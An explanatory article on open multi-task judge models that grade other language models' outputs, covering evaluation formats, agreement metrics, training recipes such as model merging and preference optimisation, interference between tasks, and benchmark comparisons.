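# Open-source multi-task judge models and the risks of using one grader for many kinds of evaluation

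## What is a multi-task judge model?

A judge model is a language model that grades the outputs of other language models. It takes in a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and it returns a verdict such as "answer B is better" or "4 out of 5". A multi-task judge is trained or built to do several kinds of grading in several subject areas. The same model might compare two chat replies, rate a summary and look for the mistake in a calculation. A specialised judge covers one kind of grading or one subject. Developers use judge models to rank systems on benchmarks, filter training data and supply the reward signal for training new models, so a judge's mistakes can distort rankings and affect the models trained with its help.

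### Why models grade models

A short program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but most requests to a chatbot have no key because many different replies would be acceptable. Older automatic metrics worked around this by counting the words an answer shares with a human-written reference answer, and they can fail on very easy cases. In an example from *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), the question is how many albums a band would have if it had released two and then produced two more. The answer "4" is right, but it shares no words with the reference sentence, so it scores zero on ROUGE and BLEU, the best-known overlap metrics. A fragment with only the band's name and the word "produced" scores 0.30 on one version of ROUGE and 0.52 on BLEU. Three newer metrics built on neural networks also score the fragment higher than "4", while the judge model gave "4" ten points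 and the fragment one.

Human graders would not make that mistake, but they are slow and they cost money. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared pairs of answers on five criteria and wrote a reason for each choice. Each pair took about 12 minutes at an average of $25 an hour, or roughly $5, which works out to about $11,000 in wages for the 2,205 pairs in the finished dataset. Zhu and colleagues' smallest judge graded 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics processors. *Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) points out that human grades also vary from one rater to the next, so paying more does not produce a perfectly stable standard.

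The use of judge models spread quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used a judge model. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation. Convenience explains much of this growth, more than evidence of accuracy does. Of the 679 papers that used a judge model, only 254 reported comparing its grades with human ones.

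### The judge as a function

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, define a judge as a function. With slightly simplified symbols:

J(p, q, R) = (c, v)

Here q is the original question and R is the set of answers to grade. The evaluation protocol p specifies the kind of grading and includes the rubric, which is the written criteria. The judge outputs a critique c in ordinary prose and a verdict v. The protocol determines how many answers R contains and what form v can take. For example, a comparison protocol requires two answers and a verdict of A or B, while a rating protocol requires one answer and a whole number from 1 to 5.

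A multi-task judge model can evaluate many subjects in many formats, while a specialised judge is built for a single format or a single field.

A protocol can omit the critique and use only the verdict. A critique is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges can produce reasons that fit their own verdicts even when those verdicts contradict the human preference.

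### The evaluation formats

An evaluation format is the form that the grading question takes. A small sum is enough to show the differences. Suppose the question is: "A café buys 4 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 15 eggs. How many are left?" The right answer is 33. Answer A goes wrong in the subtraction:

- Step 1: 4 × 12 = 48.
- Step 2: 48 − 15 = 43.
- Step 3: The café has 43 eggs left.

Answer B has the same layout, but its second step gives 33 and so does its conclusion.

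| Format | Input besides the question | Instruction | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Answers A and B | Which answer is better? | B |
| Single rating | Answer A | Rate the answer from 1 to 5, with some credit for method | 2 |
| Classification | Answer A | Choose one: no error, calculation error, misread question | Calculation error |
| Step-level check | Answer A in numbered steps | Which is the first wrong step? | Step 2 |
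| Verification with a reference | Answer A and the reference "33" | Does the final answer match the reference? | Incorrect |
| Verification without a reference | Answer A | Is the final answer correct? | Incorrect |

All six rows concern the same mistake, but they require different kinds of judgment. In a pairwise comparison, the judge decides only which answer is better, so the verdict doesn't show whether either is good. If both answers had ended in 43, the judge would still have had to choose one, unless the protocol allowed ties. (It may also favour an answer because of where it appears, which is called position bias.) The rating of 2 is the most debatable verdict in the table. A rubric that counts only the final number would make it a 1, and a generous teacher might defend a 3, so a single rating is correct only relative to a rubric. The step-level check is also ambiguous. Step 3 copies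 the wrong number from step 2, and the protocol must specify whether that counts as a second error. Asking for the first wrong step avoids the problem.

Verification depends heavily on the reference. A judge given the reference "33" only has to notice that 43 is a different number, while a judge without it must do the sum. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) measured this effect on JudgeBench, a judge benchmark made of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively right. A small judge called Kev-4B picked the right answer in 66.6% of pairs when it compared the two directly, and in 88.0% when it checked each answer against a reference written by a stronger model, GPT-5.6. The gain depends on the reference being sound. Xu and colleagues kept their judges from writing their own references, on the grounds that a wrong one can badly damage the grading.

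Research groups list the formats differently. Vu and colleagues sort their grading tasks into pairwise, pointwise (their name for single rating), classification and open-ended evaluation, where the judge answers in free text. One of their classification tasks pairs a news article about the sale of a Henry Moore sculpture with a one-sentence summary, and asks whether the article supports everything in the summary. The correct verdict is "No", because the summary says the bronze woman is sitting on a concrete plinth and the article doesn't mention a plinth. Xu and colleagues don't list classification separately, but they add step-level checks and both kinds of verification. The formats also overlap. Verification is classification with two categories, and JudgeLM makes a pairwise comparison by scoring both answers and picking the one with the higher score, with equal scores counting as a tie.

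### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match a set of trusted labels. Those labels may be objective, as with the egg sum, or they may record what human graders preferred. A judge can in principle reach 100% on objective labels, but people disagree about preferences. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, agreement between humans peaks at 82%.

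Accuracy also flatters a judge when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected if each rater kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Say a judge and a human agree on 80 pairs out of 100. If each of them chooses A half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If each of them chooses A 90% of the time, p_e is 0.82 and kappa falls just below zero, even though the two still agree on 80 pairs.

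A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the labels are distributed. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, annotators marked 94.6% of the safety comparisons as ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would be 94.6% accurate on safety with a kappa of zero. Across all criteria, the best of their twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 68.8% accuracy. A rule that always outputs the most common label reached 66.0%, slightly more than GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than this rule on macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, scoring 49.4% against 28.3%.

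For ratings, researchers usually report the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. Spearman's correlation is 1 when the judge and the humans rank the answers in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point too high has a perfect correlation but never matches a human score. This error is harmless when the scores are used to rank systems, but serious for anyone who accepts every answer rated 4 or above. On 300 answers with human helpfulness ratings, Subramanian found correlations between 0.43 and 0.50 for the better judges. Yang and colleagues pooled results from 70 papers and found moderately high median correlations for overall quality, but values near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence.

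### Grades of openness

A judge is API-only when its owner keeps the model on its own servers and users send it text and get verdicts back. It is open-weight when anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, though the owner may withhold the training data or code. It is fully open when the weights, training data and training code are all public. Companies use "open source" more loosely. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) applies the term to a model that Cloudflare offers for download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but weights and a licence are only enough to make a model open-weight.

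A judge can also be open in some parts and closed in others. Vu and colleagues trained their judge, FLAMe, entirely on public human judgments with permissive licences, but they started from PaLM-2, whose weights Google has not released. Outsiders can look up the sources of the judgments but cannot run the judge themselves.

Access to a judge's weights can affect whether a study can be repeated exactly. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) ran four open-weight judges on Apple computers, with settings that make the same input yield the same verdict every time. The two OpenAI models in the experiment did not support fully deterministic output, so it may be impossible to repeat that part of the study exactly.

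### From prompted GPT-4 to the judges of late 2026

Using language models as judges became popular in 2023, when researchers began to write grading prompts for GPT-4. According to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), Zheng and colleagues coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" that year and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. People agree with each other at a similar rate. But users had to send their data to OpenAI, which could change the model behind the API without warning.

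Several groups responded by training open judges. PandaLM and Auto-J were built on Meta's LLaMA models and JudgeLM on the related Vicuna. The first Prometheus appeared in the same year. Most of these early judges focused on one or two formats. Many were also trained on GPT-4's verdicts, which affects how their headline results should be read. JudgeLM's agreement of over 90%, for example, is agreement with GPT-4, its teacher. Zhu and colleagues compare this figure with the 82% agreement between humans, but the two figures measure different things.

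Multi-task judges followed in 2024. FLAMe's training collection covered 102 grading tasks and 5.3 million human judgments, and its developers hoped that a model trained on enough kinds of grading could handle new ones. According to Xu and colleagues, much of the later work focused on new training methods, typically using a small amount of data in a single format. In 2025, they instead trained their own judges, called FARE, on a broad collection of 2.5 million examples in five formats, covering mathematics, code, tool use and general reasoning.

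Only a minority of published studies, however, use purpose-built judges. Of the 33 papers in the multilingual survey, 26 used a GPT model as judge, three used only open models, and seven used a model trained or specialised for evaluation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine, with GPT models in 36 of 49 studies and some form of adaptation to the field in only six. The usual judge is a general-purpose model with a rubric in its prompt. It will accept a question in any of the formats above, although nobody trained it specifically to grade in them.

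The models used as judges in late 2026 are recent. *To Jev or Not to Jev*, from November, uses Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among open-weight models, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests Gemma 4, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-120B. New specialised judges also keep appearing. *RubricARROW 8B Judge* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) released a model that checks one answer against a rubric, item by item. For each item, it gives a probability that the answer meets the requirement and a probability that it does not. The final score is the weighted sum of the differences between these two probabilities, with a weight of three for a hard rule and one for a looser principle.

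A new design, the decision model, also appeared in autumn 2026. TypeSafe, a start-up, opened early access to the first one, Jev, on 14 September (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). Jev writes no text. Users send it a document with any number of yes/no, multiple-choice or scoring questions and get back probabilities and scores (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). These question types closely match verification, pairwise comparison and single rating, so a decision model can serve as a multi-task judge that gives no critique. Willison objects to the lack of critique because a number alone doesn't show what in the text produced it.

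Imitations of Jev appeared within weeks. Kev, which is built on Qwen 3.5, and Cloudflare's Clef are open-weight. Microsoft offers Decision-1 through its Foundry service and the OpenRouter marketplace, and *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) lists classification and verification among the model's intended uses. These models appeal mostly because of their price. Subramanian paid about half a cent per question to pick the best of sixteen answers with Jev and one GPT-5.6 reference, compared with 13 cents with Opus 5.5. Without a reference, however, the fourteen decision models scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on JudgeBench, below GPT-5.6 with reasoning (93.1%) and Opus 5.5 (94.7%).

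## How is one model trained for several kinds of grading?

Developers usually make a judge by fine-tuning a language model that already follows instructions. They show it examples of good grading and adjust its weights until it produces similar output. If all the examples are comparisons, the result is a comparison judge, so a multi-task judge needs examples in every format. Its developers must decide how to combine them and where to get the correct verdicts.

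### Merging two judges

One option is to train a separate judge for each format and then average the models. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prometheus 2* for single ratings and pairwise comparisons. They started with an existing set of 20,000 instructions, each with five answers, one for every score from 1 to 5, which gave them 100,000 ratings. The five answers to each instruction also form ten pairs, so they had 200,000 comparisons, in which the answer with the higher existing score counted as better. GPT-4 wrote a new explanation for every comparison.

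The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the ratings and another copy on the comparisons. If θ_d stands for the weights of the rating judge and θ_p for those of the comparison judge, linear merging gives:

θ_final = αθ_d + (1 − α)θ_p

The formula applies to each weight separately. A weight that is 0.20 in the rating judge and 0.40 in the comparison judge becomes 0.30 when α is 0.5. The merged model is the same size as each original judge, so running it takes no more compute. Averaging makes sense here because both judges started from the same base model. Two networks with unrelated starting points could store the same skill in different weights, and their average might be useless.

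The variant that Kim and colleagues adopted, DARE-Linear, works on the changes that fine-tuning made. It subtracts the base weights θ_init from each judge, sets a random share p of the differences to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, for example, a change of +0.02 becomes either 0 or +0.04, so the expected change stays the same. In its basic form, with D standing for this drop-and-rescale step, the merged model is:

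θ_final = θ_init + αD(θ_d − θ_init) + (1 − α)D(θ_p − θ_init)

The idea is that many of the changes are redundant, and the two judges' changes clash less often once most of the redundant ones are gone. With p = 0, the formula reduces to plain linear merging. DARE-Linear beat plain merging only narrowly on the smaller model, with an average correlation of 0.660 against 0.652 on ratings and an accuracy of 78.4% against 78.1% on comparisons. (The paper's list of training settings gives plain linear merging for this model, but the published scores match the DARE-Linear run.)

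Kim and colleagues also tried joint training, in which a single model learns from both sets at once. The table shows the average correlation with GPT-4's scores for ratings, and the average agreement with human preferences for comparisons.

| Training | Mistral 7B, ratings | Mistral 7B, comparisons | Mixtral 8x7B, ratings | Mixtral 8x7B, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
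| Ratings only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparisons only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Joint training made both models worse at ratings than training on ratings alone, but barely changed their performance on comparisons. Merging scored highest in every column. One of the scores averaged to get 0.624 conflicts with another table in the paper. Using the lower figure would reduce the average to 0.610, which is still the best result for that model.

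Averaging any two models can smooth out random errors, so the researchers also merged pairs of judges trained on the same format with different random seeds. These merged judges did slightly worse than a single judge, so the benefit seems to come from combining formats. The rating results are harder to interpret because the same version of GPT-4 wrote the comparison explanations and supplied the reference scores. Some of the gain could come from imitating GPT-4 more closely, but that can't explain all of it, because the jointly trained model saw the same explanations and did worse.

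### Writing every task as text

FLAMe is a single model trained on 102 grading tasks, all written in the same format. Each example is text containing instructions, the material to grade and the correct evaluation, and the model learns to produce the evaluation from the other two. A new task needs only new instructions. Vu and colleagues spent three to four hours on each dataset, reading the original research and asking its authors about anything unclear. One dataset could supply several tasks. HelpSteer, for example, supplied five because it has separate human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

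The datasets differ greatly in size, and the largest would dominate if they were all simply combined. FLAMe's developers sampled each task in proportion to its size, capped at 65,536 examples. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 32 examples, or about 960,000 examples in total. The model therefore saw less than a fifth of the 5.3 million judgments in the collection, and the choice of mixture largely determined what it learned.

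Vu and colleagues suspected that this mixture gave too little weight to some useful tasks. They devised the tail-patch method to find better proportions for a particular target, in this case RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of answer pairs:

1. Take a version of the model that has gone through part of its training on the ordinary mixture.
2. Fine-tune it briefly on one task alone, for at most 3,000 steps. Do this separately for every task.
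3. Rate each task's effect on each of five RewardBench categories: +2 for a large and stable improvement, +1 for a slight one, 0 for no clear effect and −1 for significant harm.
4. Give a weight of 100,000 to tasks whose ratings add up to 5 or more, and 30,000 for each category in which a task is especially useful. All other tasks get 3,000.
5. Train a fresh model on the new mixture.

A generally helpful task that is also especially useful in two categories gets a weight of 160,000, about 53 times that of a leftover task. The two most helpful tasks in each of three weak categories get a fixed weight of 200,000 instead. The developers chose these numbers by intuition and did little tuning.

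The new model needed only 5,000 training steps of eight examples each to reach a RewardBench score similar to FLAMe's. But RewardBench had no separate development set, so Vu and colleagues chose the training mixture using the benchmark itself. The score therefore shows that the method can tune a judge for a particular benchmark, but it is poor evidence of general grading skill. The method also tests tasks one at a time, so it can miss pairs of tasks that help only when combined.

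### Learning from right and wrong verdicts

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model only what it should write. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, also showed it what to avoid. Their judge, SFR-Judge, learned from 680,000 pairs of outputs, each with a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l for the same input x. The training loss has two parts:

L = −log M(y_w|x) / (|y_w| + |x|) − log σ(β log[M(y_w|x)/M_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[M(y_l|x)/M_ref(y_l|x)])

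M(y|x) is the probability that the judge assigns to an output, and M_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the judge can drift from the frozen copy. The second part, direct preference optimisation (DPO), falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. That can happen even when both become less likely, if the rejected output's probability drops faster, so the first part rewards the preferred output directly.

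The pairs come in three kinds:

- **Critique pairs (70%).** Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model used as a teacher, grades the same item 20 times and explains each verdict. An output with the correct verdict is preferred to one with a wrong verdict.
- **Verdict pairs (15%).** These are critique pairs with the critiques removed. In a long critique only a word or two carries the verdict, so most of the training signal goes into learning to write fluent explanations.
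- **Deduction pairs (15%).** The judge sees a correct critique and verdict and must reconstruct the answer that they describe. The real answer is preferred to an attempt by a weaker model.

Wang and colleagues retrained the smallest judge without some of these pairs. Removing the verdict pairs cut its comparison accuracy from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though the judge still wrote critiques in the test. Removing the deduction pairs cut comparison accuracy only to 80.3% and raised the correlation on ratings from 0.68 to 0.70.

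*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a similar recipe for training a judge with 8 billion parameters on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. Its developers prompted a model to write one critique supporting the correct verdict and another supporting a wrong one, rather than waiting for a teacher to make mistakes. If the true rating was 2, for instance, the wrong one was 4 or 5. Of the critiques written for wrong verdicts, 23.7% failed to match them. Only 0.8% of critiques for correct verdicts had this problem, and the developers filtered those out. They also ran a trial on each dataset before adding it to the training mixture, much as FLAMe's developers tested individual tasks.

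### Learning from the judge's own correct verdicts

A teacher model's critiques may not suit the student model, which would phrase and reason through the same verdict differently. Xu and colleagues therefore wanted FARE to learn mostly from its own writing. They considered reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for its outputs, but judged it too slow and fragile for 2.5 million examples.

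About 1.4 million of those examples came from existing datasets, which had plenty of chat comparisons but little verification and few hard reasoning problems. The team made the rest in two ways. One, *error injection*, adds a mistake to a correct example. If the correct command for a three-day forecast is `forecast(city="Oslo", days=3)`, a program can change the 3 to "three", which is the wrong type of value, or add an argument that the command doesn't accept. Nobody has to label these examples by hand, because the program introduced the error. However, a judge may learn to spot these planted errors and still miss the subtler ones that models make on their own.

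*Generate-then-grade* starts with a question that has a known answer. Several models answer it, up to 20 times in total, and the team checks each attempt against the known answer. If 14 attempts at the egg problem reach the correct answer, 33, and six do not, they provide 20 verification examples and as many as 84 comparisons between a right and a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues used twelve models from six families so that the judge would not overfit to one model's style.

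Training then repeats a short loop, called iterative rejection sampling:

1. Take a fresh batch of grading questions, 50,000 for the smaller FARE model and 250,000 for the larger one.
2. Have the current judge grade each question four times, with some randomness.
3. Keep one output with the correct verdict, chosen at random. Drop the question if all four verdicts are wrong.
4. Fine-tune the judge on the outputs that remain, starting with the questions it got right most often.
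5. Return to step 1 with the updated judge.

The team turns a fixed share of the kept outputs into direct-judgment data by deleting the critique and changing the instruction to ask only for a verdict. This serves the same purpose as SFR-Judge's verdict pairs. The share was 40% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one. These values are not finely tuned, since the larger model's average score fluctuated between 76.7 and 78.5 with no clear trend for shares between 30% and 70%. The team also compared the settings on the same benchmarks it used for its main results.

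The order of examples mattered more, but only for finding wrong steps. Putting easy questions first raised the smaller model's score on that format from 53.4 to 58.0, while its comparison score fell from 61.5 to 61.1.

The filter in step 3 checks verdicts but not the critiques behind them. A judge that guessed at random on comparisons would get at least one of four verdicts right 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), so a correct verdict with a worthless explanation can easily get through. Direct-judgment data limits this problem because it contains no explanation to imitate. The loop also discards the questions that are hardest for the judge. FARE is not entirely free of teachers either, since its smaller model began with a round of training on outputs from Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model.

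### Humans, stronger models and answer keys

Every training method needs labels that a person or a model has judged correct, and the trained judge tends to inherit their faults. Vu and colleagues used only human labels to train FLAMe because they worried about errors in model-written ones and about terms of service that forbid using a company's model outputs to build a competitor. Human labels reflect the annotators' tastes and inconsistencies, which they hoped would matter less across a large and varied collection. Annotators also seldom write down their reasons, so a developer who wants a judge that explains its decisions usually has to get the explanations from a model, as Wang and colleagues did.

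A stronger model can supply both verdicts and explanations cheaply, but a judge trained on them also learns the stronger model's mistakes. Testing the judge against that same model, as in JudgeLM, can't reveal those mistakes. The labels can also become outdated. When Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) collected public grading data for *CompassJudger-1*, they found that some of it relied on older models such as ChatGPT, and they had the newer Qwen2.5-72B grade those items again.

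For *Praetor*, Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) built about 947,000 grading examples by having two models grade each item and discarding any item whose scores differed. Human reviewers inspected 100 samples of each component, such as the questions and the critiques, and gave an average quality score of 2.75 out of 3. This suggests that typical quality is high, but an error common to both models would pass the first check, and a sample of 100 could easily miss it if it were rare.

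Answer keys don't depend on taste, so they are the soundest source of labels where they exist, mainly in mathematics, code and factual questions. But they check only the final result, so an answer that reaches the correct value of 33 through two errors that cancel out still gets the label "correct". Training on many such labels does little to teach a judge to check the reasoning unless the data also includes step-level examples. Keys are also of little use for single ratings, which made up the smallest part of FARE's training data.

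| Judge | Training examples | Where the verdicts came from | How the formats come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 | 300,000 | GPT-4 | Separate training, then merging |
| FLAMe | 5.3 million collected | Human annotators | Fine-tuning on one mixture |
| CompassJudger-1 | About 900,000 | Public labels and stronger models | Fine-tuning on one mixture |
| Selene Mini | 577,000 | Labels in 16 public datasets | DPO plus fine-tuning |
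| SFR-Judge | 680,000 pairs | Human and model labels | DPO plus fine-tuning |
| FARE | 2.5 million | Humans, models and answer keys | Repeated fine-tuning on its own correct outputs |

### Interference between tasks

All the formats share one set of weights, so training on one can damage another. This is interference, or negative transfer. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on ratings, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and g_p the gradient for comparisons. A small joint training step of size η changes the rating loss by approximately:

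−η(‖g_d‖² + g_d · g_p)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the second term is positive and training on comparisons also improves the ratings. If they conflict strongly enough, the bracketed expression becomes negative and the rating loss increases.

The weaker ratings after joint training in *Prometheus 2* are consistent with conflicting gradients, but the experiment measured final scores, so it doesn't show whether such conflicts were the cause. Kim and colleagues suggest that ratings and comparisons are similar enough to merge but different enough to interfere with each other during joint training. They acknowledge that they can't fully explain why merging works.

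CompassJudger-1's developers had far more comparison verdicts without explanations than written critiques, and they varied the share of these bare verdicts in the training mixture. They tested each version on RewardBench, which only requires choosing between two answers, and on their own benchmark, JudgerBench, which also requires critiques and prescribed output formats.

| Share of bare verdicts | RewardBench | JudgerBench |
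|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.810 | 0.633 |
| 50% | 0.823 | 0.665 |
| 66% | 0.831 | 0.697 |
| 75% | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| 83% | 0.834 | 0.438 |

Raising the share of bare verdicts to about two-thirds improved scores on both RewardBench and JudgerBench. Beyond that point, the model increasingly gave simplistic outputs and lost the ability to handle complex grading instructions, while its RewardBench score kept rising slowly. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have chosen the model that scored worst of the five on JudgerBench. Cao and colleagues settled on a mix of one part critiques, three parts bare verdicts and one part ordinary instruction data. The instruction data is unrelated to grading, but it slightly improved the model's grading scores as well as its general abilities.

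FLAMe's reweighted mixture may have a similar drawback. The version reweighted for RewardBench scored 35.9 on HelpSteer's ratings, compared with 48.4 for the original. But the original had also trained on about 24 times as many examples, so the reweighting may not explain the gap.

Other results count against a general conflict between formats. In *Prometheus 2*, joint training barely changed performance on comparisons. After one course of training on all five formats, FARE was better than its starting models at comparisons and at finding wrong steps, although that doesn't show how a copy trained on a single format would have done. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (October 2026) provides a more direct test, using small judges trained on ratings only, on comparisons only and on both sets combined, with most training settings held constant. Adding comparisons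 improved the rating judges, whereas joint training made ratings worse in *Prometheus 2*.

The two findings are compatible if interference depends more on the mixture and the details of training than on the formats themselves. CompassJudger-1's results also suggest this, since the same kind of data helped at 66% and hurt at 83%. Developers can therefore reduce interference, but only if they test every format they intend to offer.

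*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses a different problem with a similar name. When a judge grades one answer on several criteria in a single prompt, its verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria on the list, even though the answer stays the same. This happens while the judge is being used, so even a well-trained judge can have the problem.

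### Turning comparisons into ratings

Recipes from 2026 can train a judge on labels in a different format from its own output. Comparisons are the most common kind of human label, but they don't include a score for either answer. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a rating judge on them. The judge scores each of the two answers several times without seeing the other. It earns a reward when it scores the preferred answer above the other answer's average, or the other answer below the preferred answer's average. Training alternates between this judge and a second model that writes the rubrics.

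These rewards depend only on the order of the answers, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. A judge can therefore learn from the labels to rank answers correctly without learning what score counts as good enough.

*CE-RM* (2026) also uses comparison labels to train a judge that grades one answer at a time, but this judge first writes criteria from the question alone. It then applies the same criteria to every answer, so it can't adjust the standard to suit a particular answer. In preliminary tests before this training, grading with shared criteria raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences between answers, from 79.8% to 83.0%. On the original RewardBench, the gain was only 0.6 points.

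*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, here to train one judge for several tasks on material that includes images as well as text. The model produces a group of outputs for each grading question, and each output earns one reward for a correct verdict and another for following the required format. The format reward addresses the problem seen with CompassJudger-1's most lopsided mixture, where the judge could still pick the better answer but could no longer grade in the form that the instructions required.

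## Does a general judge grade as well as a specialised one?

A multi-task judge can match or beat specialised judges in several formats, but not all, and much of its skill comes from the language model it was built on.

One reason to build a multi-task judge is practical. Xu and colleagues point out that developers need comparisons to train a chatbot on preferences, step-level checks to monitor its reasoning, and verification to reward correct answers in reinforcement learning. With a separate judge for each job, a team has to host, update and test several models instead of one.

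Developers also expect skills to transfer. A model that has learned to find the wrong step in a solution should be better at choosing between two solutions. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding ratings of single responses to the training data improved a judge's comparisons. A judge that has seen many rubrics should be able to follow a new one, so users could change the criteria by editing the prompt instead of training another model. The argument for specialised judges is that all their training goes into one task, without interference from other formats.

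### The first fine-tuned judges

The open judge models of 2023 transferred badly. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran four of them on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM had been trained to compare responses, the first Prometheus to rate them, and Auto-J to do both.

JudgeLM got 82.4% of the comparisons in its own test right, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. On Prometheus's rating test, its scores correlated at only 0.398 with the reference scores. Prometheus reached 0.864 on that test but got 24.6% of JudgeLM's comparisons right. Part of this failure came from the form of the question, because Prometheus's accuracy rose to 54.2% when it rated each answer separately and the researchers compared the two scores.

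New instructions had little effect on these judges. When the researchers rewrote Auto-J's prompt to focus specifically on factual errors, its accuracy on question-and-answer items from HaluEval, a benchmark of invented facts, fell from 59.6% to 58.3%. When they instructed JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before deciding, both kept their old output format and gave no reasoning.

Huang and colleagues concluded that training on a single task had turned each judge into a "task-specific classifier". To check this, they trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of JudgeLM's size, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, nearly matching JudgeLM, so the larger model's ability to write and follow instructions added very little.

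These results count more against narrow training than against fine-tuning in general. Auto-J, the only one of the four trained on two formats, did best outside its own test set. It beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own comparisons, 72.2% to 69.0%. But Auto-J had 13 billion parameters to PandaLM's 7 billion, so its broader training may not fully explain its lead.

### SFR-Judge against comparison-only judges

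SFR-Judge, which was trained on ratings, comparisons and classification together, was a stronger test of the same idea. Wang and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter version on seven comparison benchmarks, where it averaged 84.3%, compared with 82.3% for Self-Taught Evaluator, the best comparison-only judge.

That lead depends on the choice of benchmarks. Skywork-Critic-70B, which can only compare answers, beat SFR-Judge on three of the seven, including a test of common judge biases (92.5% to 85.0%). SFR-Judge's largest advantage over both rivals was on PreferenceBench, which the developers of Prometheus 2 created. SFR-Judge had trained on data similar to theirs. Without PreferenceBench, its average is 82.3%, against 81.1% for the best comparison-only judge. On every benchmark except RewardBench, the researchers ran each judge with the answers in both orders and reported the better run,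 which makes every judge look a little more accurate than it is.

The multi-task judge had a clearer advantage when the question format changed. On a comparison test that allows ties, SFR-Judge scored 63.5% and Skywork-Critic 57.3%. On InfoBench, where the judge answers yes or no to whether a reply meets a requirement, even the smallest SFR-Judge scored 92.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2 scored 48.6%, so its training on both ratings and comparisons evidently did not prepare it for this third format.

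### FARE against specialised judges

Xu and colleagues tested FARE on seven benchmarks in 2025. In five of them, the judge compares answers. For three of these five, the researchers report *consistent accuracy*, which means the judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure. The table gives consistent accuracy for JudgeBench and When2Call, and ordinary accuracy for RM-Bench.

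| Judge | Built for | JudgeBench | When2Call | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-14B | Comparisons | 46.9 | 19.9 | 79.6 |
| RM-R1-32B | Comparisons | 54.3 | 23.9 | 81.5 |
| J1-70B | Comparisons and ratings | 60.0 | – | 82.7 |
| Selene Mini (8B) | Several formats | 21.1 | 56.0 | 71.9 |
| CompassJudger-1 (32B) | Several formats | 54.6 | 51.9 | 80.1 |
| FARE-8B | Several formats | 55.7 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
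| FARE-20B | Several formats | 64.3 | 76.7 | 90.5 |

FARE-20B did better than every other trained judge on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, including judges with more than three times as many parameters. It uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs less compute than its size suggests.

Some other judges perform very unevenly. RM-R1-14B judges reasoning fairly well but scores below random guessing on When2Call, which tests whether an assistant should use a tool, answer directly, ask a follow-up question or decline. A judge trained to compare reasoning may have had little training on that decision. Selene Mini scores well above chance on When2Call but below it on JudgeBench, even though its developers trained it for several formats. Covering many formats therefore doesn't guarantee even performance across subjects.

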